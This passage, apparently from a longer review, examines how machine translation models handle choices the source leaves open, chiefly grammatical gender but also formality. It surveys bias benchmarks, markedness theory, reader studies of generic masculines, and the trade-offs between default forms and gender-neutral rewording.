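*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) replaced every "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". It calls the resulting split between masculine and feminine translations the model's "prior bias". The paper compared three models of the same size: Llama 2, a general model; TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on translations and other multilingual text; and TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests.

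| Model | Masculine when the source gives no gender | Correct for both "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 36.7% |

The extra translation data made no difference to the default, while instruction tuning reduced it by about ten percentage points. The last column of the table comes from a stricter version of WinoMT, in which a model gets credit for a sentence only if it translates the occupation correctly both with "he" and with "she". A model therefore can't succeed by always giving the same answer. TowerInstruct got credit nearly three times as often as the other two models. It was more accurate than TowerBase for women (52.0% versus 22.6%) but less accurate for men (72.9% versus 78.4%).

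Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. When the models translated both versions of a sentence correctly, they generally gave more weight to "she" than to "he". A plausible explanation is that the models use the masculine by default, so they need the pronoun less when it is "he". The researchers point out that attention weights are only correlational evidence.

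Templates don't resemble ordinary language very closely, and ConGA fills that gap with sentences from transcribed speech. A linguist marked every person in the English whose gender the sentence left open, then checked what happened to them in Italian. Many of them raised no problem, since Italian drops most subject pronouns and some adjectives have a single form for both genders. In the cases where the translation did show a gender, the counts were:

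| Model | Ambiguous person made masculine | Ambiguous person made feminine |
|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 215 | 35 |
| mBART | 221 | 29 |

TowerInstruct's figure is 86% masculine, and that of mBART, an older translation model, is 88%. Manna and colleagues found 75% for TowerInstruct, although both studies used a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The material may account for some of the difference. Many of the open cases in ordinary speech are people who say "I" or "you" with an adjective, so there is no stereotypically female occupation to make a feminine translation more likely. A model's default therefore varies with the kind of text.

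All of these studies count a masculine generic as masculine, and ConGA's guidelines do so explicitly. The studies show which form the models write, but not whether readers take it to mean a man.

### More recent systems

The models in the two Italian studies are small and old by current standards. Larger models use clues better, but without clues they default to much the same choice. Xu, Mendes and Hsu (2026), in *A Chinese Challenge Set to Assess Gender Bias in Automated Translation*, tested eight systems on translation from Chinese into Portuguese, including versions of GPT, Claude and Qwen as well as DeepL and Google Translate. The 45 occupations in the test were evenly divided among mostly male, mostly female and mixed. When the Chinese text gave no gender, the systems used the masculine in 77.8% to 93.3% of cases.

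The systems differed much more when the source gave explicit clues to gender. In complex sentences with a feminine pronoun, DeepL's accuracy fell as low as 24.4%, while GPT, Claude and Qwen did about equally well with feminine and masculine pronouns. A model can evidently learn to use "she" as a clue without becoming any less likely to write the masculine when that clue is missing.

Turkish, like Basque, doesn't mark gender in its pronouns. In *WinoTR*, Albayrak (2026) had DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4o translate Turkish sentences into German and Spanish in mid-2025. When there was no clue to the person's gender, 62.9% of the translations matched the stereotype for the occupation. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because if half of the occupations are stereotypically male, a system that always used the masculine would match the stereotype half the time without being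 influenced by it. The word-matching software could also handle only about 57% of the material.

More context helps, but only partly. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on sentences where the only clue to a person's gender was in the preceding sentence. Averaged over eight languages, the model got the gender right 47.0% of the time when it saw the sentence alone and 67.5% when it saw the whole paragraph. The scoring is strict and sometimes penalises a harmless article, so the gain is more informative than either score. Even allowing for this, the model often kept its default gender when the preceding sentence showed the correct one.

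The newest general models in the Basque study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, date from 2025. Few tests, if any, cover gender defaults in models released in 2026. The effect of instruction tuning in Manna and colleagues' study is a reason to expect some improvement, since developers have put much more work into that stage of training. But the strongest models in the Chinese results still had a masculine default even though they had largely solved the problem of reading pronouns, so this expectation calls for caution.

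### Formality, honorifics and number

Gender has received far more attention than other forced choices, but there is some evidence on formality. Merx and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to translate English sentences from three settings without specifying a level of politeness. The table shows how often the model chose the formal version, counting only translations with a recognisable sign of formality or informality.

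| Target language | Chat about a topic | Telephone conversation | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0% | 4% | 29% |
| Italian | 1% | 4% | 29% |
| Spanish | 3% | 6% | 56% |
| German | 11% | 10% | 78% |
| Japanese | 37% | 27% | 70% |
| French | 66% | 60% | 95% |
| Hindi | 68% | 52% | 95% |

The model has no single default for formality, whereas for gender it favours the masculine everywhere. It is nearly always informal in a Dutch chat and nearly always formal in a French call centre. It adjusts to the setting without being told what the setting is, presumably because people say different things in call centres than in chats. A sentence like "I hired a worker" gives no comparable clue to the worker's gender.

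Always using formal language would be a poor substitute for this sensitivity. In languages where Gemma 3 was more formal by default, another AI model tended to judge its translations of social media posts as less suited to their purpose. The correlation was strong (−0.96) but rests on only seven languages. For news, where formality is normal, there was practically no correlation.

Some of the variation reflects real differences in etiquette. When the researchers described the setting as a public discussion forum where two people had just met, the model used formal language 89.8% of the time in Hindi and 72.3% in Japanese, but only 7.4% in German and 2.2% in Italian. The researchers attribute this to differences in how speakers of these languages address strangers online. An English speaker who can't read the translation wouldn't know that the model had made this choice.

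These figures come from one model and use a simple division into formal and informal. That division suits French *tu* and *vous* reasonably well, but Javanese and Khmer have more elaborate systems of speech levels and honorifics. Merx and colleagues tested translation into both languages but did not measure which level the model uses by default.

One of their examples contains several forced choices. Without instructions, Gemma 3 translated "I am glad that you agree" as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*. The bracketed *e* leaves the speaker's gender open, so the model offered alternatives of a sort. It offered none for "you", although *vous* can be a polite form for one person or the ordinary form for several.

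None of these studies measures how often models choose the singular over the plural, the inclusive "we" over the exclusive, or an elder brother over a younger one. Decoding works the same way for these choices as for gender, so a model is likely to be just as consistent in making them, but the results for gender can't show which form it will favour.

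## The case for using a default form

The simplest way to handle a forced choice is to make it the same way every time. Someone who asks for "I hired a worker" in Spanish gets *Contraté a un trabajador*, an ordinary sentence they can send as it stands. They don't have to answer a question, compare two versions or delete a note. The translation also keeps the meaning of "worker", which *una persona* ("a person") would lose. A default also works when there is nobody to ask.

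Spanish readers are also used to masculine generics. According to *Data From the NeFeLaE Project*, a paper on job titles, a group of many women and one man takes the masculine plural in French and Brazilian Portuguese, while the feminine always refers to women only. Spanish has the same asymmetry. *Trabajadora* specifies a woman, but *trabajador* may leave the worker's sex open. If it does, a translator who uses it by default is neither guessing nor adding to the source. The default is merely convenient unless the masculine can leave sex open, and that claim depends on markedness theory in linguistics.

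### Marked and unmarked forms

The Russian linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy developed the idea in the 1930s to describe sounds. In some pairs of sounds, one member has a feature, or "mark", that the other lacks. German has both *d* and *t*, but only *t* can end a syllable, so *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) sound the same. Because *t* remains when the difference disappears, *d* is the one with the mark.

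Jakobson extended this to meaning. In Russian, *oslica* is a female donkey, while *osël* can be a donkey of either sex. The marked word specifies a feature that the unmarked word leaves open. Haspelmath (2006), in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, describes the difference as one "between A and indifference between A and non-A". Jakobson analysed Russian verbs in the same way, with the perfective indicating that an action was completed and the imperfective leaving this open. On that analysis, a translator who doesn't know whether the hiring was completed could write the imperfective *nanimal* without asserting either possibility.

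However, an unmarked word can also mean specifically the male. If someone asks whether a donkey is an *oslica*, Russian for a female donkey, and gets the answer "No, an *osël*", the donkey is male. English "dog" works the same way. A "No dogs" sign applies to females too, but a breeder who answers "Dog or bitch?" with "Dog" means a male. *Neutral is not fair enough*, a paper on gender-fair wording, gives a French sentence that uses one word both ways. In it, a teacher has thirty-four *étudiants*, of whom only seven are *étudiants*, meaning that seven of the thirty-four students are men.

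The case for a default form depends on readers taking it as inclusive. Readers who understand *trabajador* like "dogs" on the sign learn nothing about the worker's sex, but those who understand it like the breeder's "dog" will conclude that the worker is a man, which isn't in the source. The translator can't control how readers take the word, because it is the same in both uses.

The American linguist Joseph Greenberg thought this double role reflected a general habit of human thinking. In mathematics, for example, "5" can mean the size of a number whatever its sign, or specifically +5. In 1966 he gathered evidence that unmarked forms also tend to be shorter and more frequent than their marked partners. One of his examples is Korean, where a noun without the optional plural ending can refer to one thing or several, but listeners often take it to mean one. Haspelmath explains this by frequency.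 People usually talk about a single book, so listeners assume one unless something suggests otherwise. For the same reason, readers could assume a man when they see *trabajador* in a mostly male trade.

Jakobson illustrated the idea with an unmarked option that was far from neutral. In a 1930 letter to Trubetzkoy, quoted in Wurzel's *On Markedness*, he described how the Soviet secret police presumed that everyone belonged to the anti-Bolshevik White Guard unless there was proof to the contrary. Soviet allegiance was therefore the marked option, and the police regarded anyone without such proof as an enemy rather than as undecided.

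### Haspelmath's objection

Haspelmath thinks linguists should give up the term "markedness". He counts twelve senses, including having a more specific meaning, having an extra ending, being harder to pronounce, being rare in texts, and being rare in the world. Linguists who use the word in one sense are often unaware of the others.

He also thinks frequency explains most of what the grammatical senses have in common. People shorten the expressions they use often and add to those they use rarely, so a hen's egg is an "egg" and an ostrich's is an "ostrich egg". The same principle explains why English has "priest" and "priestess" but "nurse" and "male nurse", a reversal that markedness theorists accepted only reluctantly. In a later paper, *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries*, he bases the explanation on how predictable a meaning is, again without appealing to markedness.

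Calling a default form "unmarked" can make one fact about it look like evidence for another. *Trabajador* is shorter than *trabajadora* and probably more frequent, but neither fact shows that readers take it to include women. "Masculine when in doubt" would be the wrong rule in Jarawara, which uses the feminine for people of unknown sex. A translator into Russian can't always default to the noncommittal imperfective, because the grammar requires the perfective in many contexts.

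Haspelmath also compares individual pairs of words, and finds that an "unmarked" word may pass one test of inclusiveness and fail the next. These are three of his tests:

| Test | lion / lioness | German *Arzt* / *Ärztin* (doctor) | Spanish *padre* / *madre* (father / mother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plural can cover a mixed group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm looking for a…" can include a female | Yes | Yes | No |
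| "I saw a…" can refer to a particular female | Yes | No | No |

An English speaker can say "I saw a lion" and add that it was a lioness, but a German speaker can't naturally say *Ich sah einen Arzt* ("I saw a doctor") and add that the doctor was a woman. "I hired a worker" is also about a particular person, so if the Spanish *trabajador* behaves like *Arzt*, using it as the default means saying that the worker is a man. The default is safer in "I want to hire a worker", and safer still in "We employ fifty workers". These are judgements by Haspelmath and his colleagues, and he notes that English speakers disagree about some of the English pairs.

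The case for a default is partly right, because some words have a wider meaning than their partners, and where that meaning is available, using them adds nothing to the source. But whether it is available depends on the word and the sentence, and can change over time. "America" once meant the whole continent, but English speakers used it mainly for one part, and now "I'm from America, more specifically from South America" sounds wrong. Haspelmath suggests that a word is more likely to keep its wider meaning if its partner is rare, as "bitch" is compared with "dog". If so, the more often people write *trabajadora*, the more *trabajador* will suggest a man.

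### What readers understand

Psychologists have been testing masculine generics on readers for decades, mostly in German and French. Comparable research on Spanish is scarcer.

*Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, by Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, reports a well-known 2008 experiment in French, German and English. Participants read pairs of sentences. The first sentence introduced a group by its role, as in "The spies came out", with the French and German nouns in the masculine plural. The second mentioned "one of the women" or "one of the men", and participants decided whether it was a sensible continuation. Some roles were stereotypically female, such as beauticians, some stereotypically male, such as mechanics, and some neither, such as musicians.

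The Psychologist reported that the French and German participants took longer to accept the sentences about women than those about men, even when the group consisted of beauticians. If they had read the masculine plural as fully inclusive, they should have accepted both equally quickly, at least for the musicians. Bröder and Rosar (2025) point out in *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?* that the German participants were all women, which makes the result more striking because in several other experiments women thought of women more readily than men did.

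Telling readers about the convention doesn't remove the effect. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* describes French experiments in which people had trouble accepting somebody's sister as one of a group of *musiciens*, even after the researchers had asked them to treat the masculine as generic. But a small grammatical cue can weaken the effect. In a follow-up to the 2008 experiment, German readers showed less male bias when the text included the pronoun *sie* ("they"), which is also the word for "she". French *ils*, a masculine "they", made no difference. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* notes that the follow-up combined its data with those from 2008, so it isn't a fully independent test.

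The largest of these studies asked who comes to mind. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated and extended a 2001 experiment that had only 90 participants. With twelve laboratories and 2,697 participants, they asked German speakers to name three celebrities in each of several categories, such as politicians, singers and athletes, and varied the form of the noun. In the part closest to the original, 1,479 people named up to twelve celebrities each. The average number of women was:

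- 2.47 after the masculine (*Politiker*)
- 3.6 after a word pair (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*)
- 5.52 after a form with a capital I (*PolitikerInnen*), which differs from the feminine plural only in that letter.

Another group received neutral wording and named 1.19 times as many women as the masculine group. The masculine wording therefore reduced the number of women named by about a sixth, but most of the imbalance was present even with neutral wording, when women made up only about 31% of the 18 names requested from female participants and 19% of those requested from male participants. For television presenters, the masculine and neutral wording gave nearly the same result.

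The inclusive reading does much better when researchers ask directly what a word means, rather than who comes to mind first, at least in the plural. Bröder and Rosar describe a 2012 study by De Backer and De Cuypere in which 64 German-speaking linguistics students read sentences such as one about visitors from Taiwan who were interested in Berlin's architecture. The students could answer that the people were male, female, or "male and/or female". They chose the inclusive answer 96.7% of the time for plural nouns, but they chose "male" 83.2% of the time for singular nouns and 92.2% of the time for singular occupation nouns.

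Worldcrunch's opinion piece *A cold German takedown of gender inclusive language* uses the plural figure to defend masculine generics. It argues that experiments tend to ignore how much the reading of a masculine form depends on context, number and the frequency of the feminine form. This criticism is fair, but the singular figures from the same study count against using *un trabajador* as a default.

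Bröder and Rosar make the related criticism that many of the experiments on "generic" masculines used sentences about particular people, which invite a male reading. They instead tested general statements, such as "A hairdresser usually does not work on Mondays", and asked 53 people to complete a follow-up sentence with two first names, so participants could give one name of each sex.

| Stereotype of the role | Example | Men's names |
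|---|---|---|
| Male | Programmer | 82.4% |
| Neutral | Dog owner | 59.2% |
| Female | Hairdresser | 43.4% |

Overall, 61.7% of the names were men's. Women's names were more common in the second gap than in the first, so an experiment that asks for only one name may underestimate how far readers include women. Whether the noun was singular or plural made no significant difference, unlike in the 2012 study. Stereotypes had the largest effect, and every footballer got a man's name.

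Bross and Kurz (2024) found that German readers also interpret a masculine noun rather generically when it has no feminine partner, as with *Gast* (guest), or when it is part of a compound, as with *Lehrer* in *Lehrerzimmer* (teachers' room). The result for *Gast* fits Jakobson's account, because a word without a marked partner has nothing to contrast with.

The results are probably mixed because readers know a masculine plural can include women, and will confirm it when asked, but still tend to think of men first. The masculine default can therefore reasonably be called neutral in "We employ fifty workers", but it is hard to call neutral in "I hired a worker", where the noun is singular, names an occupation and refers to a particular person.

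### Four kinds of default

The unmarked form is only one possible default. A model could also choose the likeliest option, the one that does least harm if it is wrong, or the one that the user or client has specified. The results can differ even for a short sentence like "I spoke to a nurse":

| Default | Spanish translation |
|---|---|
| Unmarked form | *Hablé con un enfermero* (masculine) |
| Likeliest | *Hablé con una enfermera* (feminine) |
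| Least harmful if wrong | Depends on who will read it and why |
| Set by the user or client | Whichever form they asked for |

The most likely form will be right more often, since most nurses are women, but unlike the masculine, it can't be defended as asserting nothing about gender. *Enfermera* can't include a man, so the translation is false if the nurse is one. Current models seem to mix these two defaults without anyone having decided that they should. The models Murillo and colleagues tested mostly used the masculine, except for nurses.

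Outside gender, languages often have no unmarked form to default to. French *tu* and *vous* each imply something about the relationship when used to address one person, and neither is neutral in every setting. It then makes more sense for the model to consider which mistake would be worse. A stranger may take offence at *tu*, while a friend will probably only find *vous* odd, so *vous* is the safer default in a letter to someone the model knows nothing about. In a group chat among teenagers, *tu* is so much more likely to be right that it may be the better choice.

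The "sentiment" field that accepts only "positive" or "negative" is harder still, because neither value can stand for both, so the argument from unmarked forms doesn't apply. If most customers are satisfied, "positive" is more likely to be right. If an employee reads every "negative" review, that value may do less harm, because the employee will see that the customer only reported a delivery. Either value would still be a fabrication, because nothing in the source supports it.

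A default set by the user or client has a different justification. The people who will use the text have decided how to handle the gap, and they may know things the model doesn't, such as a publisher's house style or how formally a company addresses its customers. They only have to give the instruction once. But they can't foresee every forced choice, so the model needs another rule for the ones they miss. Readers who don't know about the instruction may also misunderstand the result. If a company uses feminine forms for every worker of unknown sex, an outsider may think they are all women.

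### Fewer errors or fairer errors

Suppose a model translates "I hired a worker" for 1,000 different employers, and 300 of the workers are women. Nothing in the sentences shows which ones. For now, a masculine translation for a woman and a feminine translation for a man each count as an error. The table compares four rules and gives average results for the two that involve chance.

| Rule | Errors about women | Errors about men | Total |
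|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Feminine at random, 30% of the time | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Feminine at random, 50% of the time | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Always feminine | 0 | 700 | 700 |

In a workforce of 700 men and 300 women, always using the masculine produces the fewest errors, but all 300 are about women. Choosing the form at random in proportion to the workforce produces 420 errors, of which 210 are about women (70% of 300) and 210 are about men (30% of 700).

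The two aims conflict because the model can't tell the workers apart. It can only get more women right by using the feminine more often, and for every ten sentences it switches to the feminine, on average three will be about women and seven about men. That corrects three errors and creates seven. If *q* is the share of feminine translations, the expected number of errors is

300(1 − *q*) + 700*q* = 300 + 400*q*

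so any use of the feminine increases the total. If women were the majority, the same reasoning would favour always using the feminine, and all the errors would be about men.

Equal numbers of errors aren't necessarily fair either. Under the proportional rule, a woman has a 70% chance of a wrong translation and a man has a 30% chance. To give everyone the same chance, the model would have to use each form half the time, which would produce 500 errors.

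Readers also can't learn anything from a randomly chosen form. Under the proportional rule, about 300 translations are feminine, but only 90 of them are about women, which is 30%, the same share as among all the workers. If a model uses the feminine only when the source supports it, readers who know the rule can trust the feminine form.

An error about a woman may also do more harm than an error about a man, perhaps because it adds to an existing impression that women don't do this work. Always using the feminine produces 700 errors about men, while always using the masculine produces 300 about women, so the feminine does less harm overall only if each error about a woman is more than 7/3 times as bad. If harm simply adds up in this way, choosing at random is never better than the better of the two fixed rules, so it needs a separate argument, based on fairness.

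The masculine causes 300 errors only if every reader takes *trabajador* to mean a man. If Spanish readers answered like the German-speaking students, who read 92.2% of singular occupations as male, about 277 of the 300 translations would mislead them. The inclusive reading would therefore reduce the errors only slightly in this kind of sentence.

Finding out more about the workers helps with both aims. If the context reveals the sex of half the men and half the women, the sex of 500 workers is still unknown, and 150 of them are women. Always using the masculine for these 500 causes 150 errors instead of 300, and choosing in proportion causes 210 instead of 420.

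## The case for neutral wording

With neutral wording, a model doesn't have to choose between fewer errors and fairer errors. If it gives all 1,000 employers *Contraté a una persona* ("I hired a person"), it gets nobody's sex wrong. The sentence also fits workers who are neither men nor women, and the model doesn't have to ask the user anything.

People who favour neutral wording think a translation should leave open whatever the source leaves open. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023), a paper on gender-inclusive translation, describes the problem as a target language implying gender "not grounded in the source". On this view, *trabajadora* is unjustified even if the worker turns out to be a woman, because the translator had no evidence for it. *Trabajador* is unjustified for the same reason if the reader takes it to mean a man.

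With neutral wording, all 1,000 translations omit the fact that the person is a worker. If a wrong sex does one unit of harm and the lost detail does *c* units, neutral wording does 1,000*c* units of harm, while the masculine default does 300 if every reader takes it to mean a man. Neutral wording is therefore better if *c* is below 0.3. For housekeepers in the Basque Country, 96.5% of whom are women, a feminine default would be wrong only 3.5% of the time, so neutral wording would be better only if *c* were below 0.035. The case for neutral wording is strongest when the sexes are evenly balanced, or when the language has a neutral phrase that loses almost no detail.

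### The European Parliament's guidelines

The European Parliament first adopted guidelines on gender-neutral language for its staff in 2008 (European Parliament, 2018). The European Commission's translators already had a section on the subject in their English style guide ten years earlier, according to *The Directorate-General for Translation's gender-neutral English guidelines (1998-2022)* (2023).

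The Parliament wants to avoid wording that implies "one sex or social gender is the norm". Its guidelines are not binding, and they put fidelity first in translation, so translators keep gender-specific language that an author used on purpose. Interpreters have less freedom to find neutral phrases, because they have to keep up with fast speakers without editing what they say.

The Parliament's advice differs between languages. For English, it recommends neutral nouns such as "police officer" and "Chair". For German and the Romance and Slavic languages, it considers it "almost impossible" to create widely accepted neutral forms from existing words, so it describes other approaches, including feminine job titles and pairs such as *tutti i consiglieri e tutte le consigliere* (all the male councillors and all the female councillors). It also allows the masculine generic as an exception for the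 names of functions.

A pair is not strictly neutral. The Italian phrase means that the councillors include both men and women, which "all the councillors" does not. For a single worker, the pair would be *un trabajador o una trabajadora*, which is as unnatural as Jakobson's "either two or more than two brothers". When a text refers to a particular person, the Parliament recommends using the form that matches the person's gender, but a translator who doesn't know the person's gender can't follow this advice.

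### Techniques and their costs

Much of the research on neutral translation concerns Italian, which marks gender on nouns, articles, adjectives and many verb forms. The examples below come from *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests of gender-fair writing.

| Technique | English | Usual Italian | Neutral Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with one form for both sexes | I am glad | *Sono contento* / *contenta* | *Sono felice* |
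| Collective noun | doctors | *medici* | *personale medico* ("medical staff") |
| Adding "people" | those enrolled | *gli iscritti* | *le persone iscritte* ("the enrolled people") |
| Describing an activity | politicians | *politici* | *chi svolge attività politica* ("those who carry out political activities") |
| New ending | the professor | *il professore* / *la professoressa* | *lə professorə* |

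*Felice* is as short and ordinary as *contento*, and no reader will notice that the translator was avoiding a choice. Collective nouns are also inconspicuous, and *GeNRe* (2025), a system that rewrites French in neutral language, relies on them. However, they can change the meaning, since "medical staff" may include people who aren't doctors, and they don't suit individuals. The Spanish *Contraté personal* ("I hired staff") leaves out the worker's sex, but also the fact that there was only one worker.

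Adding "people" or describing an activity makes the sentence longer and usually more formal. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) gives several professional Italian versions of a sentence that begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The usual word for pensioners, *i pensionati*, is masculine. The neutral versions *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"), *le persone in pensione* ("retired people") and *chi percepisce una pensione* ("those receiving a pension") are longer but keep the meaning.

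One of the Spanish translators was less successful and changed the meaning to avoid a masculine article. *Pensionista* has the same form for men and women, so only the article in *los pensionistas* is masculine. The translator dropped it by writing *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). The English sentence is about pensioners in general, but the Spanish one would be true even if only a few were in favour.

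New gender-neutral endings preserve the meaning without lengthening the text. The Italian schwa, ə, replaces the vowel that shows gender, so it works even when the text refers to one worker. Readers are less likely to accept it because it is conspicuous and isn't part of standard Italian spelling. The European Parliament thinks people are more likely to accept bias-free language if it is "natural and unobtrusive", and it advises against forms like "s/he" because they make a text harder to read.

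Models also make mistakes with the new endings. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) includes a manual check of sentences that Llama 3.1 70B rewrote with the schwa. In 29% of them, the model added the schwa to words that didn't need it, such as those for "the option". In 28%, it used the schwa in the right place but got the form of the word wrong.

### Neutral pronouns in English

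Singular "they" is an easier solution for a translator working from Finnish or Turkish into English. The European Parliament accepts it in sentences like "Someone may not know their tax number", though it doesn't consider "themself" established yet. Singular "they" adds no length, but readers may mistake it for a plural.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 participants to read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" referred to a group, to one specific person or to no one in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". The participants had little or no difficulty telling one specific person from a group. But they were all women aged 20 to 27, whom Hartmann chose partly because young women are more likely to use singular "they", and he had left out comments where the meaning of "they" was impossible to determine. Other readers may find the pronoun harder to interpret,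 especially in a translation that provides little context.

The best model in the study, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, more often than all but one of the human participants. It did worse on singular "they" than on plural "they", but its score on the singular was not significantly lower than that of the better participants.

*Translate With Care* avoids the ambiguity by using "one" instead. Its 3,950 test sentences are in six languages without gendered pronouns: Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. The context shows whether English needs "he" or "she" in 1,567 of them, and the reference translations use "one" for the other 2,383.

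This choice can add an implication that the source doesn't have. One Finnish example is about a Muslim king and a Christian queen, and its reference translation ends with "One is helpful and kind." Most English readers would conclude that the other is not. "They" would suggest that both are kind. "One of them is helpful and kind" might sound more natural, but it has the same unwanted implication as the reference translation.

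GPT-4 got 89.3% of the sentences with a clear answer right but only 36.0% of the whole set. Since sentences with a clear answer make up about 40% of the set, its accuracy on the rest, the neutral sentences, must have been about 1%. Google Translate scored 55.5% and 22.2%, which implies even less success with neutral sentences. The reference translations partly explain this failure, because a system is unlikely to write "one" unless told to. But the systems also clearly favored masculine pronouns. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used them four to six times as often as feminine ones.

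Training made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned mBART-50, an older translation model, by training it further on 1,810 of the sentences and rearranged versions of them. It then scored 87.6% on the test sentences, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in its training data. A version trained only on Indonesian scored 78.3% across all six languages.

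The improvement came with a loss of general translation quality. On ordinary texts, the model's scores on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, fell in all six languages, with the largest drop in Persian, from −0.14 to −0.35. A company could limit this loss by using the specialised model only for sentences with an unresolved pronoun, but it would first need a way to identify those sentences.

### Recognising when neutrality fits

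Models rarely produce gender-neutral translations without instructions. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) had Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 translate English sentences from European Parliament debates into Italian. None of the sentences revealed the gender of the people they mentioned. Only about 3% of the translations were even partly neutral, and most of those seem to have been accidental results of translating literally.

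When the researchers then gave GPT-4 three examples of neutral translation, 65–70% of its translations were fully neutral and about 15% were partly neutral. The examples worked almost as well when they contained none of the terms in the test, so GPT-4 had learned a general method rather than a list of replacements. But because every sentence needed neutral wording, the experiment couldn't show whether GPT-4 would keep a gender that the source states.

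The mGeNTE test, which Savoldi and colleagues introduced in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, has 6,000 entries, with 1,500 each for translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half of the English sentences give a person's gender, for example with "he" or "Mrs", and need a gendered translation. The other half don't give it and need a neutral translation. Each entry comes with a gendered and a neutral reference translation.

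The researchers tested five open-weight models. They prompted each model to label a sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly, and gave it two examples of each kind. They also varied the rest of the prompt, sometimes including guidelines on neutral wording.

The table shows the models' macro-F1 scores for labelling the sentences. Macro-F1 gives the two labels equal weight and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The German figure for Qwen is calculated from its average over the four languages.

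| Model | German | Greek | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | about 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The translations were much less consistent. All the models reliably used gendered forms when the source gave a gender, but they often also used them when it didn't. In many cases a model wrote the label "neutral" and then a gendered translation. For several combinations of model and language, the translation matched a "neutral" label less than half the time. Only Qwen in Spanish and German and Phi 4 in German did clearly better.

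Neutral translation was least successful in Greek and Italian. Greek was also the models' weakest language in general, but their Italian was otherwise good. Qwen was the best model overall. Llama 3.3 70B came second in Spanish and Italian, and Phi 4 came second in German and Greek. The guidelines helped, especially with the larger models. Without them or the introductory instructions, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

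The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output, to find out why its translations did not always match its labels. The label depended mainly on the description of the task. The translation depended more on the guidelines and the examples of neutral wording, and the label Qwen had just written contributed about equally to neutral and wrongly gendered translations. Qwen made surprisingly little use of the source sentence when choosing the label. It seems to have checked for words like "he" and "her" and labelled the sentence neutral if there were none. That works in this test, where sentences stand alone, but would fail if the clue to a person's gender were in another paragraph.

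*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* reports that in a sample of 50 translations by Llama 3.1 70B, 6% were fully neutral and 82% were fully gendered. The sentences came from the original Italian test that mGeNTE extends. Only half of the sentences in that test call for neutral wording, so the 6% should be compared with about 50%. The model's overall accuracy was 56%, and it would have scored 50% by using gendered forms every time.

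Results for models released in 2026 are hard to find. *ProText* (2026), a study of misgendering in rewritten English texts, includes encouraging examples from GPT and Gemini. When a customer wrote about ordering a gift for "my husband", Gemini referred to "the customer" and "their husband", without assuming that the customer was a woman. But English has "they" and many neutral nouns, so a model that can write neutrally in English won't necessarily find a good neutral phrase in Italian.

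### Scoring neutral translations

A test of neutral wording can't have a single correct answer for each sentence. For mGeNTE, three professional translators per language each wrote neutral versions of the same 200 sentences. Their versions were identical in only 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek. A program that accepted only one translator's wording would mark most of the other translators' work as wrong.

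Savoldi and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to classify each phrase about a person as masculine, feminine or neutral. They counted a translation as neutral only if every such phrase was neutral. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations. The match rate ranged from 89% in German and Greek to 96% in Spanish.

This method doesn't show whether a neutral translation is good. As Savoldi and colleagues pointed out in the 2024 study, a test of neutrality alone would accept *Sono triste* ("I am sad") as a translation of "I am happy". So they had three native speakers judge GPT-4's translations for both neutrality and acceptability. The judges agreed almost perfectly on neutrality (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on acceptability (0.48 on a comparable scale).

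One disputed translation turned "journalists" into *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo* ("people working in journalism") and "human rights activists" into another phrase with "people". Two judges found the repetition awkward but didn't reject the translation outright. The third did, partly because somebody can work in journalism without being a journalist. All three were researchers who knew neutral language well, so ordinary readers may disagree even more.

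### Objections and readers' reactions

Neutral wording can sound evasive. Someone who says "I hired a person" seems to avoid saying what the person was hired to do. In the GPT-4 study, the judges found roughly 20–30% of the neutral translations borderline or not fully satisfactory. They also rejected a translation that turned "three actors in this field" into "three people" because it lost too much of the meaning.

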